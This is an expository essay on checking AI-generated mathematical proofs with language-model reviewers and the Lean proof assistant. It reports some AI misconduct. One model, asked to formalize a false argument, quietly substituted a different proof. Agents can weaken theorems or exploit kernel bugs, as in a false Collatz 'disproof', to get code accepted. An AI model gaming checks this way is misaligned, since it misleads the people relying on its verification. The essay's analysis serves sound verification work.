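Expert annotators passed 42 solutions when they made the answer key for Hard2Verify, but a second reading showed that five of these were invalid. One of the five is about cutting a rectangle into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution relied on the false claim that the pieces must then be parallel strips. Cutting a square in half horizontally, and then cutting the lower half in two vertically, gives three pieces that are not parallel strips. The two lower pieces share a corner, but it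 lies in the middle of the upper piece's side, so no three pieces share a corner.

### Errors found in research papers

To check real papers, the developers ran OSVerify with frontier models. They reviewed eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve or make progress on a central problem in its area, on topics including unit distances in the plane and the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. In every preprint, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all eleven papers still held after revision.

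A pass-or-reject verdict would be of little use for papers like these. All of them needed corrections, but their main theorems still held, so authors and readers needed a list of the errors. The reviews also don't report a false negative rate, and Nie and colleagues count the mistakes that experts confirmed but not the false alarms.

The Manin constant conjecture in number theory had been open for more than fifty years when Zhuoni Chi, Ping Nie and Liu obtained an AI-assisted proof. According to Liu, twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that the human authors had also missed and suggested repairs for the three places it affected.

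This suggests that a good procedure can make up for a weaker model, but a single case is weak evidence. If each of the twelve rounds had a 10% chance of finding the error, all twelve would miss it 28% of the time. Developers are also more likely to write up the drafts on which their tool succeeded. Liu is a co-author of both the number theory paper and OSVerify.

In another case that Liu describes, Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of Joel Kamnitzer's conjecture that two bases from representation theory, the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, coincide. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed the draft, and OSVerify then found a major error. Once GPT-6 Pro had fixed this, ChatGPT and Codex went over the new version three more times without raising an objection, but OSVerify detected a second error, which also broke the proof. A repair needs the same scrutiny as the original proof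 because it is new mathematics.

Other checkers have also found fatal errors. Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, describes a case on the blog of the security firm zkSecurity. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had announced a construction of SNARGs, which are very short certificates that a computation is correct. Cryptographers celebrated because the construction relied only on a standard assumption called learning with errors. A few days later, Guan announced that the paper contained a bug, found by Google's Gemini, that she and Yogev did not know how to fix. They removed the main claim and saved some other results.

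### Feedback before submission: the STOC 2026 trial

Theoretical computer scientists tried using a model to check proofs on a larger scale in November 2025. Before the final deadline, authors preparing papers for STOC 2026 could ask for a review by a Gemini-based system, built by Google researchers and now called the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). Under the terms in STOC's *Experimental Program*, only the authors and the organizers saw the reviews, not the programme committee. Two of the four organizers, David Woodruff and Rajesh Jayaram, sat on that committee.

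*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more general version. One agent divides a paper into segments by theme and gives the harder ones more computing time. Other agents review the segments with access to the whole paper. A final agent merges their reports and uses Google Search to find and remove references to papers or theorems that do not exist. The STOC version concentrated on finding logical errors in proofs.

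*Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the STOC trial had opted in. PAT reviewed slightly more than 4,700 submissions in all, but about 4,500 were from a similar trial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, so only about 200 were from STOC.

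The organizers received 124 survey responses from STOC authors, and 97% of respondents said they would use the tool again. About 12%, or 14 people, said it had found a significant error in a theoretical result, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix. One team had to change or add seven or eight pages because of what they called "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Vijay Vazirani of the University of California, Irvine, reported a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm, which he fixed in time.

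Jayaram and colleagues think that these errors would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise, which is plausible given how little of a long proof a STOC committee promises to read. But the 12% comes from people who chose to answer a survey and counts only errors they recognized. The trial also had no comparison group, so its effect on the number of errors in the submitted papers is unknown.

### False alarms

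Only 56% of the STOC respondents considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. They could tolerate the errors because authors know their own proofs and can quickly dismiss a bad objection. A referee with the same report would have to investigate each claim. Jayaram and colleagues report that false claims that a proof is incorrect were one of the most frequent complaints, and the only one of the three main problems they had not yet fixed.

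Running a checker repeatedly makes the problem worse. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible issues per run, with a 10% chance that each run includes a critical error. After ten runs, a person would have to sort through about a hundred issues to find one critical error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the 2025 paper that introduced the SPOT benchmark of published errors, shows that false reports once far outnumbered correct ones. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were correct.

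PAT found 89.7% of the 29 known equation or proof errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT. A single request to the same Gemini model found 55.2%. These figures are not comparable with the 2025 result, because Jayaram and colleagues used a subset of the papers and graded by meaning instead of requiring an exact match. The figures also don't count the false errors each method reported. The corrections to these papers are public, so Gemini's training data may have included some of them.

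Many false alarms come from what specialists leave unsaid. STOC warned authors that the tool might flag passages that relied on "folklore" results, which experts in an area all use but nobody has written down. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) shows how a strict checker runs into this problem. Its agent splits a proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in detail, recording what comes from the proof, what comes from outside sources and what is trivial. A step counts as verified only if the agent can prove or precisely cite every outside result the step uses. The agent accepts the proof when all the steps are verified, and rejects it after confirming a flaw or making no progress in five consecutive attempts.

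Sun tested the agent on 21 machine-written answers to First Proof problems. The agent rejected all ten invalid proofs but also three of the eleven valid ones, a false negative rate of 27%. One of the three concerned a subgroup of a Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume such groups are linear, meaning they can be represented by matrices. The general definition does not require this, so the agent did not assume it. It accepted the proof after Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's original conditions.

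The perfect score on invalid proofs comes from only ten proofs, so it is compatible with a true TNR of about 75%. A simpler method, in which the same model read the proof sentence by sentence without the detailed records, also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. It accepted one invalid proof that the agent caught, but also one more valid proof than the agent did. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps". He suspects that Gemini had seen First Proof material in training, which would make published problems a poor test of new checkers. Without that exposure, the result would mean that a single well-worded request outperformed his whole procedure.

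### Shared blind spots

A second model is most useful for checking a proof when it makes different mistakes from the first. A fresh copy of the model that wrote the proof, like the reviewer in Jenne and colleagues' study, is more likely to make the same mistakes. Using models from several companies should help, and MathErrataBench gives some idea of how much.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, introduces this benchmark. The benchmark consists of 200 arXiv preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most came to light because authors corrected them in later versions. The issues include false proof steps, missing assumptions, faulty algorithms and claims that go beyond what the paper proves, but not typos. Eleven models each read every paper once and listed the issues they found, and another model compared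 their lists with the known issues.

GPT-6 Astra found the most issues, 77.4%, including 45 of the 47 most serious ones, while the next three models each found between 52% and 54%. But it found every known issue in only 46% of the papers, and it found them all with the right severity and description in only 12% of the papers. All the models were weaker on the prose around the theorems. On average they found 53% of the broken proof steps but only 35% of the exaggerated claims.

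The other ten models found 90 of the 162 issues that GPT-6 Astra missed, so a mixed panel catches more than its best member. All eleven models missed the other 72. If all 717 issues had been equally hard and the models had missed them independently, the expected number missed by all eleven would have been less than one. Most of the 72 were minor, but 14 needed more than a routine repair and one was serious. Some errors are evidently hard for every current model, so agreement among eleven models is much weaker evidence than agreement among eleven independent checks would be.

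MathErrataBench doesn't penalize false alarms. GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 issues per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models, although the papers contain fewer than four known issues on average. The extra reports may be unrecorded errors or false alarms, and the scores don't separate the two. The benchmark may also overstate the share of errors that the models find, because it leaves out errors that no author has noticed.

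### Why a clean report is not a proof

The chance that a proof with a clean report is valid depends on what share of the candidates were valid to begin with. In the example with 2,000 candidates, OSVerify passed 893 proofs, of which 95 were valid. A proof that passed had only an 11% chance of being valid, up from 5% before the check. If half of the candidates had been valid, that chance would have been 69%. Frontier models should have a higher TNR than the weak models in that test. But even with a TNR of 95%, a proof that passed from these 2,000 candidates would have only a 50% chance of being valid.

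A clean report is even weaker evidence that a proof is correct if the author revised the proof until the checker reported no errors. Suppose the checker passes 42% of invalid proofs, as OSVerify did on FirstProof-Eval, and a model submits five different invalid proofs of the same theorem. If the verdicts are independent, at least one will pass with probability 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 93%. Every generate-and-verify agent selects proofs in this way. A reader who sees only the final report cannot tell how many versions of the proof came before it. It is safer to give the finished proof to a different checker that was not used during the revisions, although both checkers may still miss the same errors.

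Reports of errors are more useful to a human reader than reports that find none. A reported error points to a particular passage, and a specialist can check the objection without reading the rest of the proof. For example, 21 = 3 × 7 refutes any claim that implies 21 is prime, whether a person or a machine proposed the counterexample. But to confirm a report of no errors, the specialist has to check the whole proof.

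## What a proof checked in Lean guarantees

A proof can still be wrong when a language model finds no errors in it. By contrast, Lean's kernel applies fixed rules to every step of a formal proof, so an invalid proof fails no matter how many times it is submitted. Unless the kernel has a bug, a theorem that passes is proved. However, the kernel checks only the theorem stated in the code, not the prose paper where most people will read about it.

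### What the kernel certifies

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement such as "m + n is even" is also a type, and its elements are the proofs of that statement. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the type of the proof expression and compares it with the statement. Commands such as `omega` only help to build the expression. If a command malfunctions or a language model writes nonsense, the expression has the wrong type and the kernel rejects it. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the person or program that wrote the proof.

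A successful check establishes that the coded conclusion follows from the coded definitions and the axioms the proof uses. Lean's logic is close to that of ordinary mathematics, which officially rests on ZFC, a list of axioms for set theory. According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), Werner and Carneiro had already shown that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if the same is true of ZFC extended with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The paper goes further and shows that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which is about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's last theorem is one such statement. For these statements, someone who accepts the extended set theory can trust Lean's rules and need only worry about whether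 the kernel implements them correctly.

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof. *The Footprint Moved*, an Artificial Wasteland web page about applying them to 26 Lean files, condenses the questions roughly as follows.

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
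2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Buzzard had no reason to expect OpenAI's October proofs to fail these tests, but at the time nobody had yet carried them out systematically.

### Does the formal statement match?

Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives an attempt to write it in Lean that amounts to the following:

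```
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The code compiles, but it does not express Fermat's last theorem. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. Taking a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The code still compiles because `def` defines a proposition without asserting it, just as "7 is even" is grammatical but false. No proof of the statement would compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice the mistake. Requiring a and b to be positive fixes the statement.

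An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, construct an example from the default values that Lean uses for undefined expressions. Suppose a textbook defines k as the least natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and sets r = 1/(k + 1). There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r does not exist. But Lean's function for the least element of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. In the code, k is therefore 0 and r is 1, and Lean correctly accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though the textbook's r is undefined.

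Such mismatches are common when models translate statements. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that formalized 143 statements from theoretical computer science. Nearly all the results compiled, but only 57–62% had the same meaning as the original. The underlying models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are not the strongest available. Failed proof attempts would presumably also have exposed some of the mistranslated statements.

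In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the project among the milestones of automatic formalization. The Lean users whom Bastounis and colleagues quote were much less impressed. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. Other language models had done most of the checking for faithfulness.

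Formal code has one advantage over prose here because it makes authors state assumptions that prose can leave hidden. In *Objects without morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to restate theorems in the language of a more general theory, and 60.6% of the restatements covered more objects than the original did. A vector space, for example, is a module whose scalars form a field, so changing "every vector space has a basis" to "every module has a basis" drops that condition and makes the statement false. In Lean, the author has to declare what the scalars are, so a reader can see whether they must form a field.

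Lean code can also be free of mistakes and still prove less than the paper claims. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper claims a proof without restrictions on dimension, residue field or characteristic, but the main theorem in the code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. The code proves this corollary, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement", but the full conjecture still depends on the paper's prose proof. Chen and colleagues similarly report that 22 of the 121 results in theoretical computer science had no complete Lean verification. Their system later supplied three of the missing proofs, one of which needed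 about a hundred auxiliary claims.

### When the statement itself is long

How much a person has to read depends on the definitions behind the statement, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines, but Mathlib states the hypothesis in two:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
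```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then s has real part 1/2. The code excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there and Lean supplies a default value. A mathematician can compare this statement with a textbook in a few minutes, but also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Human reviewers have examined that definition, and it comes with proofs of the function's familiar properties.

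The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so the statement uses definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

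He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. He reasons that if the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof would compile. This is strong evidence against omissions, but it would not reveal a definition that was too broad. If a line of code let in every group with some loosely described property, the theorem would be easier to prove but weaker. Someone therefore still has to read the 5,600 lines, although that is a tiny task compared with refereeing the proof.

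A formal statement can need a lot of code even without a proof. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

A few tests can support the human reading, such as proving simple consequences that the definitions should have. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, suggest changing one assumption or constant at a time and running the check again. If the proof still works without an assumption that the theorem needs, something is wrong. They also recommend translating the code literally back into words and comparing the result with the original paper. Two models from different companies will sometimes catch each other's slips, so they go too far in counting agreement between two AI systems as no evidence that a translation is faithful, on the grounds that both may misread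 the original paper in the same way. But when a sentence in that paper is ambiguous, only its author can settle which reading was meant.

### Does the code compile?

The largest proofs are difficult to compile. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, because unknown code might in principle delete his files, and his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled.

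Formal proofs used to be much smaller because people had to write them. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says how densely equal spheres can fill space, took about 20 work-years and ran to roughly 500,000 lines. Claude's proof of Fermat's last theorem is 26 times as long as Hales's proof and more than five times the size of Mathlib. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, mentions a repository of over 50 million lines for a single theorem and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines.

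Lean's kernel checks every line of a proof equally strictly, so a long formal proof is as certain as a short one. But checking a long proof can require a machine that some mathematicians lack. They have to rely on someone else's report that the code compiled, which is still far easier to confirm than a referee's opinion.

### Which axioms does the proof use?

Lean code can compile without proving the theorems it states. Lean users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean accepts the theorem with only a warning. An author can also declare any statement an axiom and then cite that axiom as a one-line proof of the statement. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including a special one for `sorry`.

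An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they are grouped into classes. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, much like the axiom of choice in set theory. If a proof uses any other axiom, the author has to explain it.

The list of axioms a proof uses can change even if nobody edits the proof. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that used two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in Lean 4.36.0, because the newer version looked up a different library fact. The theorem still means the same thing, but an author who claims to have avoided the axiom of choice should say which version of Lean they used.

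The results for the site's 26 files also suggest which of Buzzard's questions needs the most attention, though they come from one small site's own files. Six kernels accepted all the files. The latest version of Lean could not compile two of them, and eight theorems now listed an axiom that the site had not mentioned. Thirteen statements on the site's pages also claimed more than the files proved, which checking the files with more kernels would not have caught.

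### A false disproof and a second kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, even though it contained no `sorry` and both Lean's kernel and a second kernel called nanoda accepted it.

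*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the bug let Lean's kernel accept a proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Lean users define many objects by listing the ways to build them. A tree, for instance, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To process such nested definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If a definition had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Someone could supply an expression of the wrong type and use it to prove `False`. Any statement follows from `False`, so the bug could just as easily have been used to "prove" the Collatz conjecture.

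Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Lean's release notes (2026) record another such bug from 22 July, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug could not get a false proof past Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest, but the notes for 28 July warn that the Collatz bug could.

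Nanoda has separate code and did not share the Collatz bug. But the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, questions whether second kernels are worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that won't start either. Isabelle uses an older design that doesn't need stored proofs, because only a small, protected part of the program can create theorems.

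De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. He also had new evidence from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used a security model to search Lean's kernel and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. Although these bugs did not come from proofs in circulation, they show that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses. Two kernels still give weaker protection against an agent that searches for flaws in both than against accidental errors.

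None of this gives much reason to doubt existing Lean proofs. The Collatz bug could be reached only by a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks it, so an ordinary proof is unlikely to have exploited it by accident. A model that tries everything to get its code accepted is a greater concern, because it might find such a route without being asked to.

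By October, Lean came with a fix for the bug, four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of the new kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, in Lean itself under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and also proved it consistent. Whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. So if the set theory is sound and the software that runs con-leche has no faults, con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Another new kernel, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust. It guards against faults in the software that compiles and runs con-leche.

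De Moura acknowledges that external kernels cannot yet handle the largest projects, so Buzzard's fourth question is hardest to answer for the proofs that nobody can read.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI released its September 2026 proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force as both a prose paper and a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two proofs and found that they differ. The researchers accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the prose proof is wrong, but they object to treating the code as evidence that the prose proof is correct.

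They illustrate the problem with a polynomial. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. The factorization is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0 while p(0) = 1. The model had instructions to write this argument in Lean. Instead it returned a valid proof from the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

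An agent formalizing a proof usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, whether or not the code still follows the author's argument. This encourages the agent to substitute a different argument. If the author's argument is wrong, the agent can succeed only by departing from it.

One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes papers is between the prose and Lean versions of a lemma about an operator N, which takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction on a torus (a square with opposite sides joined). The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives. The prose version requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version requires bounds on m + 5.

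The prose argument is short enough to check by hand. Split F into waves, each with a frequency k = (k₁, k₂). If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Undoing N multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|), and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^m. Altogether this leaves

(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = (1 + |k|)⁻³,

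which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a series with the exponent −4 instead, and so needs one more derivative. The prose bound is therefore also correct. It is stronger than the formal one, and the formal proof of the main theorem manages without it. This mismatch is harmless, but one can tell only by checking the prose.

In the second example, the paper shows that two solutions of the equations are the same by bounding a term involving pressure by a quantity B, which measures the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean version of the bound also contains a quantity A, which measures the gradient of that difference. The paper's proof relies on a published theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same operators, which introduces an extra derivative. So Lean has checked neither the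 paper's version of the bound nor the argument for it.

OpenAI describes the code as a formalization of "the results presented in" the paper. This is accurate if "results" means the main theorem, but readers could easily take it to include every numbered lemma, which would be false.

Eigner and colleagues call code "statement-faithful" if it proves the theorem that the author claims, and "argument-faithful" if it also follows the author's proof. Statement-faithful code is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but someone who wants to learn the method or borrow a lemma from the paper needs argument-faithful code. In OpenAI's chapter on two-player games, for example, the reversed condition made the printed lemma wrong, although the formal proof was right.

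Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always decide whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. A text may define a number as the least n for which some equation has no solution, and no algorithm can tell in general whether such an n exists. They conclude that the task is harder than the halting problem, a classic problem that no computer can solve in every case. The result concerns all conceivable texts and does not prevent a mathematician, or a model, from checking a particular paper.

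A different argument can be an improvement. Chen and colleagues found that their agent sometimes simplified a proof, for example by choosing A + B + 1 where the original had the larger of A and B. A model could also write new prose from the finished Lean code. This text would probably be closer to the formal proof, but someone would still have to compare the two.

### Why one paper told readers to trust none of its proofs

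*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5 writes proofs and another checks them. Le Duc and Liberti (2025) report that it solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and settled almost a third of 66 open conjectures about cyclic numbers. However, the version of 7 November 2025 begins with an unusual warning that readers should not take any of the proofs as correct for now.

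Once the checking model accepts a proof, the model that wrote it translates it into Lean. A person compares the formal assumptions and conclusion with the original ones, and Lean checks the rest. A backlog built up because people had to do part of the formalization, which took much longer than Le Duc and Liberti had expected. They were also still asking experts to verify the proofs. The results therefore rested on one model accepting another's proofs, and Le Duc and Liberti were right not to treat that as proof.

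Le Duc and Liberti explain that their method, even when complete, guarantees only the formal proof. The person checking compares the assumptions and conclusions of the prose and formal proofs but not the steps between them, so the prose proof may still be wrong. Le Duc and Liberti consider such an error very unlikely but potentially catastrophic, because people tend to trust anything labelled "formally certified".

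### Formalizing one's own paper

The backlog in 2025 came from the work of writing Lean code, which models can now do. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor says that he and a colleague began formalizing their papers with language models in February 2026 and had two in Lean within a month. More than a dozen people in his research community have since done the same. Taylor had taken a Lean course the previous autumn and says he was probably the worst student in it, but about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that the formal statements matched his theorems.

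Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, explain the process for mathematicians who want to verify their own results. They suggest that beginners start with the Natural Number Game, an interactive introduction to Lean, and join the Lean community's online chat. They also stress learning to read Lean statements, so that authors can make sure that the formal theorem agrees with the one in their paper. This takes far less time than learning to write proofs. Their first example is the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2:

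```
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The assumptions, that a and b are real numbers and neither is negative, come before the last colon on the first line. The conclusion comes after that colon, and the proof would replace `sorry`. A reader can ignore whatever follows the `:=` and still understand the theorem's statement.

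To practise, the three authors had a model translate the same theorem twice, once with a subtle error, and tried to identify the faulty translation. The guide also provides basic prompts for formalizing papers of up to 150 pages that rely on nothing outside Mathlib. If a paper cites a theorem that Mathlib lacks, someone has to formalize that theorem as well or add it as an explicit assumption. Adding it as an assumption makes the Lean proof conditional, and the paper should say so.

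Settling the statement before a model starts on the proof is also wise, because an agent that gets stuck can otherwise make progress by weakening the theorem. Turing Agent reviews the main theorem and its definitions first and then keeps them fixed.

Taylor also uses Lean while he is still developing a paper. A long paper on differential equations often has five or six largely separate parts, and an author may discover only at the end that they don't fit together. He has a model formalize each part as a "checkpoint" so that he can take more risks with the rest of the argument.

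## Who does the checking, and what it costs

The verification burden of a proof is the time, expertise and money needed to decide whether it is right. Authors can take on some of this burden by formalizing a paper before submitting it, which saves a referee some work, or leave all of it to others by posting a machine-written proof without reading it. Tao (2026), in the lecture slides *Math 2.0*, observes that mathematicians built many of their institutions and incentives for an era of "proof scarcity", when solutions to open problems were rare and usually took an expert to find. Refereeing is one such institution. A referee can spend eight to ten hours on a paper that took months to write, but cannot spend that long on every paper that a model wrote in an afternoon.

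### Four jobs for one reader

Besides checking whether a proof is correct, a careful reader has to find out whether the result is new, judge whether it matters, and understand the argument well enough to explain it to someone else.

Lean takes over most of the work of deciding whether a proof is correct. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much reading this saves for the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The formal proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, or about 7,200 pages at 3,000 characters per page, while the statements that a person has to read take up 55.6 kilobytes, or about 19 pages. But those 19 pages contain 218 definitions written specially for these results, not taken from a library that other people had reviewed, and only a specialist can tell whether such a definition is the right one. Four weeks after the release, people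 still disagreed about whether one of the ten formalizations meant what it was supposed to mean.

El Louadi argues that machines can check only the derivation, so easy checking shifts the burden to experts instead of removing it. This is right if "check" means certify, but language models can still give fallible help with the rest. For example, a search engine such as Matlas may find an older version of a theorem. Importance is harder to assess because, as Tao notes, mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof but not on which mathematics is interesting. A machine-written proof can also pass every check without giving its readers any insight, as Tao pointed out in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025).

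### A hundred papers a day

Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct and one contains an error, perhaps a wrong sign deep in a calculation. Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, would not rely on this system. He would have to read all 100 papers to find the flawed one, so he would spend his days confirming correct proofs and might still miss the error. If each paper took eight to ten hours to check, one day's output would occupy 100 to 125 referees for an eight-hour day.

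Kontorovich accepts that the published literature may be less than 99% correct. But readers of human papers can judge reliability from the quality of the exposition, the handling of awkward cases and the use of standard techniques. If a single system writes 100 papers and one is wrong, readers can no longer use these signs to find it. He adds that 99.99% accuracy would not help, because any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable.

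This last step goes too far. Suppose a theorem relies on fifty of the papers and errors are independent. At 99% accuracy, the chance that all fifty are sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.99%, it is 99.5%. Mathematicians already build on a literature whose error rate is unknown but not zero. Kontorovich's point about telling good papers from bad ones is more persuasive, since an error does more damage when nobody knows where to look for it.

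He proposes formal proof as the remedy, because it would spare him from reading the 100 proofs. He would gladly use a system that wrote only ten papers a year if each came with a formal proof and he could read the formal statements well enough to confirm their meaning. When he wrote this in September 2025, he could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, and new mathematics was growing faster than the formal libraries. Formalization had also been very slow. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, recall that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a formalization project proposed by Peter Scholze, took a community of volunteers about eighteen months.

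Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's last theorem suggests that writing the code is no longer the main obstacle, but someone still has to read the statements. If they were as long as the ones El Louadi measured, the statements for 100 papers would fill about 190 pages and contain some 2,200 new definitions. One person couldn't read that much in a day, but it is far less than the proofs.

Some specialists do not want to read AI-written code. In *Blog posts from 2026*, the set theorist Asaf Karagila (2026) criticized an OpenAI preprint on the Partition Principle, a statement closely related to the axiom of choice. He had not read the accompanying Lean proof and did not intend to, and some of his readers thought this was a reason to disregard his criticism. That seems unfair, because Lean's kernel checks the proof so that nobody has to read it. Someone still has to read the formal statement, however,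 and few people are better qualified to do so than a set theorist.

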